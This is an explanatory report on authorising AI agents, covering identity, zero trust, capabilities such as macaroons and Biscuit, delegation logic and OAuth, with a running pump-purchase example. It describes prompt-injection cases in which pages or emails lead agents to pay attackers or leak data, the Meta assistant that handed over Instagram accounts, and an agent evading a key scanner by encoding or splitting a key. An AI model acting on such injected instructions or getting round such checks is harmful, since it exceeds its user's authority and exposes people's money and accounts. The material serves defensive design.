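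### What exactly is "the agent"?

The rule for the pump works only if the company can tell which agent is making the request. Booth and colleagues treat this as an open question and ask the industry what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, separates several things that people mean by an agent's identity. One is the model, meaning its trained weights and their origin. These stay the same until someone retrains the model, but they can't distinguish Dana's agent from a stranger's that runs on the same model. Another is the configured software: the standing instructions, tools and credentials that turn a model into a purchasing agent. Dana and a colleague may both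 use that configuration. A third is the workload, one running process on one machine. The same configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once.

Even a workload may be too broad, because one process could buy a pump for Dana and later buy filters for somebody else. The company would then also need to identify the task session. The last thing to identify is the operator, the person or organisation answerable for the agent. The credentials that record whom an agent acts for are a separate mechanism from those that identify the program.

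A company needs more than one of these identities because it uses them for different purposes. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in a model, the company will want to block every agent that uses it. If a single process starts placing repeated orders, the company should be able to stop it without stopping the others. And when an auditor asks who bought the pump, the company needs to identify more than the container and server the agent ran on. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating it.

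Many organisations don't yet identify each agent separately. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. With a shared key, the policy engine can't distinguish Dana's agent from any other program that has the key, and its contextual history mixes all their behaviour.

### Workload identity, keys and attestation

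Workload identity is the most mature of these identities, and cloud operators developed it for ordinary software. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for naming running programs and issuing them credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it. An administrator first registers a rule, such as one that says a process may use the name "purchasing-agent" if it was started from a certain software image on one of certain machines.

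When the process starts, it requests an identity from a SPIRE service on the same machine. The service gets the process's details from the operating system or the platform that started it, rather than from the process itself, and compares them with the registered rule. If they match, SPIRE issues a certificate containing the name and a public key, and gives the process the matching private key. The certificate typically expires within about an hour, and SPIRE renews it automatically while the process runs.

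Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. Binding the credential to a private key prevents the thief from using it without that key. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, but a process with a key-bound certificate must also sign fresh data with its private key each time it connects. Someone who finds the certificate in a log cannot do this. A protocol called DPoP provides similar protection for the access tokens that many web services use. In Dana's case, key binding stops the impostor who copied her agent's token, but not one who has taken over the agent's machine and can use the key there.

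Attestation is evidence about what a machine is running, produced by something other than the program being checked. SPIRE's check of a process is a simple form. In a stronger form, a security chip or processor computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the result, so that a remote service can compare it with the expected fingerprint. A match can show that the agent started from the approved version of its program, but that version may still have flaws. If the program calls a model on another company's servers, the attestation covers the program but not the model that chooses the actions. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, can't substitute for attestation of the model because they contain no cryptographic proof that a deployed model matches its description.

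The WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, is extending workload identity to requests that cross several systems. Otsuka and colleagues evaluate ten standards, regulations and guidance documents and rate only their combined entry for WIMSE and SPIFFE as ready for production, but they note that it provides identity but not authorisation. An individual draft submitted to the group proposes an arrangement specifically for agents, but its security sections are unfinished.

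All of this evidence can be correct while the agent is doing something wrong. If Dana's agent follows an injected instruction to pay another account, its program is unchanged, so the fingerprint still matches. The certificate is still valid and the process still holds the right key. The injected instruction changed the text in the model's prompt, which none of these mechanisms examine. Otsuka and colleagues observe that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". Re-checking identity more often would not help, because each check would give the same result.

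### What official bodies and firms recommend

NIST's work on agents is still at an early stage. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to apply zero-trust principles to agents and list standards that a demonstration project might use. One is Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, resources and policies as a graph and can update permissions when a specified event occurs. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses. The announcement of a November talk by Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, still describes the demonstration project as planned. According to the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI is short for "super intelligence"), NIST has released a summary of the comments and will now take feedback continuously, without deadlines.

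Respondents to a separate NIST request, on the security of agents more generally, also called for better ways to identify agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) says Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and others want unique verifiable credentials for agents, narrowly defined permissions and revocation at machine speed. It also found a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of these firms sell identity or security services, which weakens their agreement as evidence that such services are needed.

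The most specific official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It includes a hypothetical case close to Dana's. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent.

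The agencies attribute this kind of failure partly to stale "allow" decisions, where a system checks permissions at start-up and keeps relying on the result. They recommend that a central policy decision point verify identity and authorisation for each request. The 2020 document was ambiguous on this point, and the agencies adopt the stricter reading. Each agent should have its own keys or certificates and an entry in a trusted register, and the system should refuse any agent or key that isn't listed. Agents should present fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, and attest that they are running the expected code, unmodified.

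Even with these measures, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Buying a pump is a debatable case, because the sum is small but the agent needs access to a company payment account. In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised that a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions, particularly where an agent may deal with third-party services, as Dana's must.

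Firms that build agents have published their own versions of zero trust. Microsoft's *New tools and guidance*, which announced its "Zero Trust for AI" programme in March 2026, extends verification from an agent's identity to its behaviour, and extends least privilege to models, prompts and plugins. It warns that manipulated or over-privileged agents can become "double agents". Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) sets out three tiers of measures to suit organisations' differing experience and tolerance for risk, and calls for permissions limited to each task. It acknowledges that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions.

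### Valid credentials and harmful requests

Anthropic's concession is the main objection to relying on zero trust for agents. Rose and colleagues made a similar one in 2020, when they wrote that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious employee, may still access whatever the account is allowed to access. They also foresaw that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task they had no right to perform themselves. They were concerned with automated programs that manage network security, but the description fits prompt injection well.

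In another hypothetical case from the six agencies, a company gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update on all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that investigators might need. The policy engine would have found that the agent was genuine and had valid permission to write files.

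Defenders of zero trust can reply that this policy was too coarse. An agent that installs updates does not need to change logs, so a policy that limited it to particular folders would have blocked the deletion. If the engine had also received the identity of whoever gave the instruction, it could have refused because that employee had no authority over the logs. Similarly, changing the pump rule from "may use the purchasing account" to "may pay approved suppliers up to 200 euros" would block a payment to the attacker. The reply is often right, because many apparent failures of zero trust are failures to apply its own principle of least privilege.

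A supplier's page might still lead the agent to buy a pump that doesn't fit Dana's machine. The supplier is approved, the price is 180 euros and the purchase meets every condition in the rule. The policy usefully limits the damage to 180 euros paid to a known firm, but it can't establish that Dana wanted this pump.

Contextual algorithms might catch some of the remaining cases by noticing unusual behaviour. The six agencies recommend giving agents reputation and trust scores that fall when the system detects an anomaly. Anomalies are harder to detect in an agent than in the human resources employee with 20 to 30 records a day. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same input to an agent can produce different outputs, so the system has no stable pattern of behaviour to compare against. A strict threshold will then interrupt legitimate work, and a loose one will miss attacks. A good reputation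 is also weak evidence of how an agent will respond to a malicious page it has never seen.

Finer policies also take time to evaluate. If each decision takes 50 milliseconds, a turn with 300 tool calls needs 15 seconds for decisions, which is tolerable for a purchase. If the engine has to consult an outside service and each decision takes a second, the same turn needs five minutes. The company could save time by reusing decisions about reading the supplier list, while making a new decision for every payment so that no payment relies on outdated permissions. Rose and colleagues also warn that an entire organisation could stop functioning if its central policy engine becomes unreachable.

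Writing the policies is probably the larger burden. Rose and colleagues recommend separate criteria for every resource, agreed between the people responsible for the data and those responsible for the work that uses it. They expect the system to deny some legitimate requests during an initial tuning period. A company with 20 kinds of agent and 30 resources has 600 combinations to consider before it sets any limits on amounts or recipients. Microsoft's zero-trust workshop, which covers much more than agents, now includes 700 security controls.

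Standing policies can't cover the details of each task either. The finance office might allow agents working for maintenance managers to spend up to 1,000 euros per order, because some pumps cost that much. The gateway would then let Dana's agent buy a 900-euro pump. Dana stated her 200-euro limit only in her message to the agent, so the gateway can't enforce it unless the company records it in the policy engine for this purchase or attaches it to the permission the agent presents.

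## Capabilities, or permissions carried by the request

Dana's company can enforce her 200-euro limit by attaching it to the permission her agent presents when it pays. This kind of permission is called a capability, and it specifies a resource and the operations allowed on it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) traces capabilities to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, who described them in 1966, when engineers were working out how several programs could safely share one computer.

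An access control list stores one column of the access matrix, and a program's capabilities store one row. A service that uses a list identifies the requester and looks up that name, while one that uses capabilities checks the capability sent with the request and may not need to know who sent it.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that capability systems and access control lists differ in how programs use their rights and how those rights change. People often treat the two as equivalent because the rows and columns of the access matrix contain the same rights, but the matrix shows only which rights exist at one moment.

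With an access list, a program names a resource and the system separately looks for a matching permission. Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. For example, a program on a Unix computer opens a file by supplying only its name, and the system allows this if the program's account has access. A program that uses capabilities has to select one, and the capability it selects also determines the resource.

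An access list also has to name everyone who may use the resource, so administrators tend to list user accounts, which change slowly, rather than running programs. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated each running program as a separate subject. Workload identities have since made that easier, but the company would still have to add Dana's two helpers to the purchasing account's list and remove them a few minutes later. With capabilities, her agent can give each helper a permission directly.

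### Hardy's compiler

The standard argument for capabilities comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes what happened about eleven years earlier:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX.
2. Engineers changed the compiler to record usage statistics in a file called STAT in the same directory. To make this possible, they gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX.
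3. SYSX also contained BILL, a file with the company's billing information.
4. Users could ask the compiler to save debugging output in a file of their choice. One user gave it the name of BILL.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system saw that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

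The operating system had correctly identified the compiler as the source of the request. Identifying the user as well would not have been enough. If the system had allowed anything that either the user or the compiler could do, the user could still have overwritten BILL. If it had required both to have permission, the compiler could no longer have written its statistics for users with no access to STAT. The request needed to specify whether the compiler was writing to this file under its own authority or the user's, but it contained only the file's name.

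Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could have rejected file names in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to files there. Rejecting only BILL would have left other sensitive files unprotected. Tymshare eventually let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using. Other programs soon needed more than two, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

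In a capability system, the compiler would start with a capability for STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the output file instead of its name, and the compiler would use that capability for the debugging output and its own for STAT. A user without a capability for BILL could not make the compiler write to it just by knowing its name. Lecture slides from UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* show how to do something similar on Unix. The program that launches the compiler opens the output file with its own limited permissions and passes the open file to the compiler.

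### Agents as confused deputies

If Dana's agent acts with all of her account's permissions, it is in the same position as the compiler. A supplier's page can name a bank account, much as the user named BILL, and the agent supplies the permission to pay it. The agent could also supply access to her mailbox and the payroll files.

The exposure grows with every tool a user connects. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security software company Semgrep, describes an agent connected to files, a database, email and a command line. The agent has all four sets of permissions, so an instruction in an email can lead it to run a command, and nothing marks the request as having come from the mailbox.

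*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies three differences from Hardy's case. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Its authority comes through a chain of people, companies, helper agents and services. The malicious request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's output, not as an explicit command. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance helper without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can authenticate the helper but has no way to detect that the instruction came from an email.

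In 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House account, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June. Without using hidden text, they asked the assistant to send password resets for other people's accounts to email addresses they controlled, and it did. The campaign lasted nearly seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*. TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026) reports that Meta's filing with the Maine attorney general listed 20,225 people, though Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher figure. Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the reset links and made affected users change their passwords.

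Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* explains the case in Hardy's terms: the assistant could reset accounts that the people talking to it had no power to reset themselves. Meta said that the assistant had worked as designed, but that another part of the system had failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. Stack Overflow concludes that a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts. It recommends that the software check, outside the conversation, whether the logged-in user owns the account.

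That check works for users who are logged in, but people often use account recovery because they can't log in. Meta could then send a single-use link to the email address already on file and prevent the assistant from changing anything until the user opens it. The link would be a capability to reset one account, and a persuasive message could not replace it. Owners who had also lost access to that email would need another, probably slower, route.

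### How macaroons add limits

Hardy's capabilities worked inside one computer, where the operating system could prevent forgery. On a network, a capability is usually data that programs send to each other, so cryptography has to prevent forgery instead. Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced a simple design for this, called macaroons, in 2014. Macaroons also support attenuation, which means passing on a permission with added limits, so the receiver gets no more than the giver had.

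Macaroons use a function called HMAC, which combines a key and a text into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. Suppose the payment service has a secret key K. To let Dana pay from the purchasing account, it chooses an identifier, id, for the permission and computes

sig₀ = HMAC(K, id)

Each condition on the permission is called a caveat. To add one, the holder uses the previous signature as the key:

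sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, caveat i)

Dana's software adds three caveats for the pump:

sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "the payee is an approved supplier")

sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "the amount is at most 200 euros")

sig₃ = HMAC(sig₂, "the time is before 17:00 today")

The macaroon she gives her agent contains id, the three caveats and sig₃. It doesn't contain K or the earlier signatures. When the agent pays, the service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with sig₃. If they match, it checks that the order satisfies every caveat.

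Now suppose the agent finds a pump for 180 euros and asks a helper to buy it. The agent can compute sig₄ = HMAC(sig₃, "the amount is at most 180 euros") without contacting Dana or the payment service. It gives the helper id, all four caveats and sig₄. The helper can add further limits in the same way but can't remove any:

| What the helper tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Deleting the 180-euro caveat | Fails. The shorter list needs sig₃, which the helper can't derive from sig₄ |
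| Changing "180" to "1,800" | Fails. The service computes a different signature |
| Adding "the amount is at most 1,800 euros" | Has no effect, because the limits of 180 and 200 euros still apply |
| Paying 180 euros to an approved supplier before 17:00 | Succeeds |

The new limit applies only to the helper. The agent can still spend 200 euros with its own macaroon, and if it forwards that macaroon, the helper can too.

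The service also checks each order against the caveats separately. If both helpers present macaroons to order a 180-euro pump, both orders pass. To prevent this, the service has to record that it has already accepted an order under this id, because the cryptography does not track earlier orders.

### Biscuit and UCAN

Any service that verifies a macaroon needs the secret key K, so it could also create macaroons. This doesn't matter when the payment service verifies only the macaroons it issued. But if Dana's company wanted 20 suppliers to verify purchase permissions themselves, each supplier could forge them. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) considers this a reason to use public-key signatures, which anyone can verify with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can produce.

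Biscuit is a token format that lets a holder add limits to a permission before passing it on. The issuer signs the first block of the token, which contains the permission and a fresh public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. To add a limit, the holder uses that private key to sign a new block, which contains the limit and another fresh public key. The holder then passes on the token with only the private key that matches the new public key. The receiver can't remove the latest block because it doesn't have the private key that signed it.

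In UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks), every participant has its own key pair. Dana would sign a token addressed to her agent's key, and the agent would sign another, with narrower permissions, addressed to the helper's key. The service would follow this chain of tokens back to the owner of the resource.

| Design | What a service needs for verification | How a holder adds a limit | Can someone use a copied token? |
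|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroons | The issuer's secret key | Computes a new HMAC | Yes, unless a caveat prevents it |
| Biscuit | The issuer's public key | Signs a new block with the key that came with the token | Yes, unless a condition prevents it |
| UCAN | The public keys in the chain | Signs a new token addressed to the receiver's key | Only with the receiver's private key |

Prakash partly overstates his objections to the alternatives. He writes that UCAN tokens grow quadratically with the number of delegations because each one contains the one before. Newer versions of UCAN avoid this by referring to earlier tokens by their hash, a short fingerprint. He also calls macaroon caveats too simple for time or budget limits, but a caveat can be any text that the verifying service understands, and expiry times are a standard use. The shared secret is the more serious problem with macaroons.

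### Capability systems for agents

Several recent systems apply these designs to agents. CAPMAS, which Zhou and Zhang describe briefly, selects permissions by comparing their meaning with the task, then issues them as macaroons. The HMAC chain prevents helpers from widening their permissions, but it can't correct a mistake in the initial selection. If CAPMAS mistakenly gave Dana's agent a limit of 1,000 euros, a payment of 900 euros would pass.

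Prakash's AIP (Agent Identity Protocol) builds on Biscuit. The first block of a token lists who is granting the permission, the tools it covers, its budget, its expiry time and how many times agents may delegate it. Each agent that delegates the task adds a block with the next agent's name, narrower limits and a reason for the delegation. The last agent can add a block that records the result and its cost.

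The protocol added little delay in Prakash's tests. With two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it accounted for 2.35 of the total 2,749 milliseconds. A token with five delegations was under 2.5 kilobytes, and the service could verify it in less than a millisecond. The tests ran on one machine, so they don't include network delays, but the agents' processing would probably still take up most of the time on a real network.

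The security results are less informative. In Prakash's test, AIP rejected all 600 attacks and ordinary signed tokens rejected 400, but the 600 were six attacks repeated 100 times each. The two that ordinary tokens missed broke rules specific to AIP, which limit the number of delegations and require a reason. Any non-empty text satisfies the second rule. The budget is a ceiling for each token, and the verifier doesn't add up what agents spend, so two helpers with separate 200-euro tokens could each buy a pump.

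*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) addresses Hardy's problem with file names. A check may approve a coding agent's request to read config.txt because the name looks harmless, even if config.txt is a link to a file of passwords. Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), runs the agent in a sandbox that can communicate only with a program called a broker. The broker works out which file, program or destination a request actually refers to, and uses that to decide whether to allow it. When the broker carries out the request, it checks that it is still acting on the same object. Commey calls this authorising objects instead of names. ZTAC is not a pure capability system, because the agent still asks by name, but it addresses much of the same problem.

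Commey tested ZTAC against 74 scripted attacks, including recreations of 10 publicly disclosed incidents. A list of permitted tools stopped 8 of the attacks, and the same list combined with an ordinary command sandbox stopped 18. ZTAC blocked 58, held 14 for a person to review and let 2 succeed. It completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows, partly because it doesn't let programs start other programs, which software builds often need to do. Requests that didn't start a program typically took 4 to 7 milliseconds.

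Commey designed both the defence and the attacks, and tested them on one small software project, so the results may not extend to attacks he didn't think of. He found eight flaws in his own system while testing it, and seven came from confusing a name with the object it referred to. In one, a reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a link. The agent then pointed the link at a file containing a database password and reused the approval. Commey fixed all eight flaws, but this kind of confusion is evidently easy to reintroduce, even in a system built to prevent it.

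Most existing agent software is far from this level of control. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) examined four popular agent frameworks and found that three had no confinement and the fourth had only partial confinement. Semgrep proposes introducing capabilities in phases. In the middle phase, servers accept capabilities but fall back on ambient authority when a request doesn't include one. This makes adoption easier, but an attacker could bypass the protection by omitting the capability. Hardy had already warned that systems combining capabilities with older mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

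### Theft, withdrawal and oversight

One objection to capabilities is that thieves can use them. A basic macaroon works for anyone who copies it, and agents give thieves new ways to copy it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* describes people pasting OAuth tokens, which many web services use to grant access, into an agent's prompt. A malicious page could then cause the agent to paste the token elsewhere.

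Caveats limit the damage a stolen macaroon can do. Someone who steals Dana's can pay only approved suppliers, up to 200 euros at a time, and only until 17:00, whereas someone who steals her password can do everything she can. The company can also bind the macaroon to the agent's private key, and have the software around the model attach the macaroon to payments so that it never appears in the prompt. *AGENTCAP* (2026) binds each capability to one agent and one session, and a gateway checks it just before a call reaches the tool. Agents can exchange messages, but receiving a message does not give an agent the sender's permissions.

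Capabilities are also harder to withdraw than access-list entries, because the owner can't delete a capability that another program holds. Miller and colleagues reply that the owner can plan for this by inserting an intermediary, a method David Redell described in 1974. Dana would give her agent a capability for a small program that forwards orders to the purchasing account, and keep the ability to switch that program off. Doing so would disable the agent's capability and every copy the agent had passed to its helpers. However, the intermediary must be running whenever the agent makes a payment. AIP mostly avoids withdrawal by using tokens that expire within an hour, though an agent could still buy a pump in that time.

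Access lists also make oversight easier. The finance office can read the purchasing account's list to see who may pay from it. It can't produce a similar list of macaroon holders, because they can copy their macaroons and pass them on without telling anyone. Some critics have concluded that capability systems can't confine permissions to a chosen group of programs.

Miller and colleagues reject this conclusion for what they call object-capability systems, in which the operating system or programming language controls how capabilities move. A program in such a system can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to contact. If no path connects Dana's agent to an outside program, the agent can't pass its permissions to that program.

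But Miller and colleagues accept the criticism for systems in which capabilities behave like keys that anyone can copy and hand over. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens are much closer to such keys, since an agent can send them anywhere it can send text, so the 2003 reply doesn't cover them without further controls. Binding a token to a private key makes a copy useless without that key, but a holder who is allowed to delegate can still issue a new token to someone else.

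### Predicting where a right can spread

The finance office may also want to know who could later obtain the right to pay. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman showed in 1976 that this question has no general solution. They modelled a protection system as an access matrix with a fixed set of commands. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes subjects and objects. For example, a command might add "pay" to the helper's row if the agent has "pay" with the copy flag.

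A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell of the matrix that didn't contain it before. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system of this kind, whether a right can leak. Their proof uses the matrix to imitate a computer. A chain of subjects represents the computer's memory, the rights in their cells represent its contents, and the commands carry out its steps. The commands are arranged so that a right leaks exactly when the imitated program halts. An algorithm that could always determine whether a right can leak could therefore also determine whether any program halts, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible.

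The result doesn't rule out an answer for a particular system, and the question is decidable for some restricted types, such as systems whose commands each make only one change and systems that can't create new subjects or objects. But agents often create helpers, and one delegation often changes several things.

Attenuation avoids the problem by limiting every transfer. Let P₀ be the set of permissions in Dana's grant and Pᵢ the set after the i-th delegation. If each delegation can only remove permissions, then Pᵢ ⊆ Pᵢ₋₁ at every step, and by induction

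Pₖ ⊆ Pₖ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ P₀

for a chain of any length k. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves this for skills, which are add-on packages for agents. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves a version for agents in general, on the condition that an enforcement point verifies the credential at every step. It also cites tests of a system called cA2A on 5,400 generated delegation chains, in which verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per step.

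If P₀ doesn't include the payroll files, no helper can get access to them through Dana's grant, however many helpers there are. The company can establish this without predicting what the helpers will do, but it can't use the bound to predict which of them will get the right to pay. The bound covers only Dana's grant, so if a colleague separately gives a helper access to payroll, that helper has the permissions from both grants.

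### Combining legitimate permissions

An agent can cause harm by combining permissions, even if it stays within the limits of each. Suppose Dana's agent has one capability to read her mailbox, where it can find the delivery address, and another to send messages through the supplier's contact form. Instructions on a malicious page lead it to copy the mailbox's contents into the form. The agent has permission for both operations, so neither capability blocks the leak.

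Hardy's solution worked because the compiler's code fixed the purpose of each capability. An AI agent decides what to use each capability for while it runs, and outside text can influence that decision. Miller and colleagues acknowledged in 2003 that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but doesn't guarantee it.

In both attacks that succeeded against ZTAC, the agent had permission to read an access key and to send data to a particular server. The broker scanned outgoing messages for text that looked like a key, but the agent got past the scan by encoding the key in one attack and splitting it between two messages in the other. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves more generally that if a destination is both authorised and visible to an attacker, no capability check that ignores the content and quantity of the data can prevent a leak to it.

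One response is to restrict combinations of actions as well as individual permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds such restrictions to attenuation. According to Zhou and Zhang, it keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations. Its guarantee assumes that somebody has specified the right restrictions and that the system decides on one action at a time.

Commey suggests giving no agent both access to sensitive data and a way to send data out. Dana's company could let one helper read the mailbox and return only the delivery address, and have a second helper, without mailbox access, deal with the supplier. The second helper could not leak the mailbox as long as the first returned only an address, so the company would have to check the data passed between them.

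## Delegation from a person to an agent and onward

When one of Dana's helpers sends a payment order, the payment service must confirm that the order traces back to Dana and that she allowed it. A macaroon can carry the limits she set, but it doesn't have to name anyone. Delegation credentials name the person who gave the permission, the program now using it and, in some designs, the programs in between.

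### Impersonation and acting on someone's behalf

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, distinguishes two ways for one principal to use another's rights. In impersonation, the service can't distinguish the agent from Dana. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can identify it as acting for her. A credential that allows impersonation can still be limited to a single use or to an hour.

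An agent that logs in with Dana's password impersonates her, and so does one that operates a website through a browser where she is already logged in. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) says this is common and that the outside service can't see it happening. If the payment service finds that the purchasing agent is faulty, it can't block the agent without blocking Dana. If Dana disputes an order, the records can't show whether she or the agent placed it. NIST considers this especially serious in finance and health care, where organisations need evidence that prevents people from denying transactions they made.

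Companies can give their own agents separate identities, but an online shop has little control over its customers' agents. NIST expects people to keep sharing their credentials unless the secure method is also the easy one. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is in the early stages of work on credentials that tie an agent to its user.

### When a request counts as Dana's

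Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993), developed a logic for deciding whose request a service has received. One of them was Butler Lampson, who had described the access matrix two decades earlier. The logic uses three expressions:

- *A says s* means that principal A has made the statement s, which may be a request.
- *A controls s* means that the service trusts A about s, so if A says s, the service accepts s.
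- *A speaks for B* means that whatever A says counts as said by B.

Let r be the request "pay this supplier 180 euros from the purchasing account". The payment service can accept it from the agent as follows:

1. Dana controls r. The account's access list establishes this.
2. Dana says (Agent speaks for Dana). This is her signed delegation.
3. Dana controls (Agent speaks for Dana). The service lets her choose who speaks for her.
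4. Agent says r. This is the agent's signed order.
5. From 2 and 3, Agent speaks for Dana.
6. From 4 and 5, Dana says r.
7. From 1 and 6, the service accepts r.

Without line 2, the service has only the agent's claim that it works for Dana, and the derivation stops. Line 3 is an assumption about trust. Abadi's later slides, *Calculi for Access Control*, turn it into a general rule called the hand-off axiom.

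This delegation gives the agent too much authority because the decision treats the agent's requests as if Dana had made them. If r is "open the payroll files", the same seven lines still hold, since Dana controls that request as well.

Abadi and colleagues therefore use compound principals. "Agent quoting Dana" makes a request when the agent says that Dana says r, with or without proof that she appointed it. "Agent for Dana" also requires a delegation from her. The derivation then changes:

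1. Agent says (Dana says r).
2. Dana has delegated to Agent, as her signed certificate shows.
3. From 1 and 2, (Agent for Dana) says r.
4. (Agent for Dana) controls r, according to the account's access list.
5. From 3 and 4, the service accepts r.

The payroll server's list names Dana but not "Agent for Dana", so the server refuses the agent. Dana can also limit the delegation by taking on a role, such as "Dana as pump buyer", and the purchasing account can attach the 200-euro limit to that role. The access lists therefore determine what her certificate allows, which is why Abadi and colleagues call the meaning of delegation "a matter of policy or convention".

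If the agent passes the task on to a helper, the order comes from "Helper for (Agent for Dana)". Moving the brackets to give "(Helper for Agent) for Dana" changes the meaning, because the helper then need not have checked any evidence that Dana appointed the agent. The logic lets a service derive the second form, which is weaker, from the first, but not the reverse. The logic also leaves out time, so a service has to check separately that an order is recent and not a replay of an old one.

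### Consent, scopes and access tokens

OAuth is the usual way to make such a delegation on the web. It lets a user give an application access to an account at another service without handing over a password. People use it, for example, to let a calendar application read their airline bookings.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the version of the specification dated 28 July, applies OAuth to agents' tools. Suppose the payment service offers its functions through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server:

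1. The agent's software sends a request without a credential. The server refuses it and replies with the scope it requires, such as "payments:create", and directions for finding the authorisation server, which issues credentials.
2. The software opens Dana's browser at the authorisation server. The request specifies the scope and the MCP server's address.
3. Dana logs in and consents. The authorisation server sends a temporary code back to the software.
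4. The software exchanges the code for an access token. It must also present a secret that it created in step 2, so a thief can't use the code alone.
5. The software attaches the token to every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, covers the operation and has the right audience.

A scope is a label for a type of access, and each service defines its own. The audience is the service that the authorisation server issued the token for. If the agent also connects to a malicious price-comparison server, that server receives a token with itself as the audience, so the payment server must reject that token.

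The scope "payments:create" covers a payment of any size, so Dana's 200-euro limit still appears only in her message to the agent. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can describe a permission in more detail, such as one payment of up to 200 euros to an approved supplier. The payment service would still have to define and enforce those fields.

A service can also treat consent for one client as consent for another. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on MCP servers that act as intermediaries for another service and present the same identifier to it for all their clients. Dana approves the intermediary once, and the other service records this in a cookie in her browser. An attacker then registers a program with the intermediary and sends Dana a link. When she clicks it, the other service finds the cookie and skips the consent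 screen. The attacker receives an authorisation code and can exchange it for a token to act as Dana. To prevent this, the intermediary must ask Dana to approve each client separately.

### Naming the agent through token exchange

The token exchange standard describes how a program can trade one token for another. The program sends the authorisation server a subject token, which identifies the person it is acting for, and an actor token, which identifies the program that will use the new token. The server can then issue a token that names both. If the program sends only a subject token, the new token can only support impersonation. Even with both tokens, the server may leave the actor out of the new token.

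Suppose Dana's agent has such a token and one of its helpers exchanges it for a token of its own. In simplified form, the result might be:

```
{
  "iss": "login.danas-company.example",
  "aud": "payments.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "authorization_details": "one pump, at most 200 euros",
  "exp": "17:00 today",
  "act": {
    "sub": "helper-2",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
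  }
}
```

The first two fields give the issuer and the audience, "sub" names Dana as the subject, and "exp" gives the expiry time. The outer "act" field names the current actor, helper-2. The nested "act" field names the previous actor, which passed the task on. The authorisation server signs the whole token.

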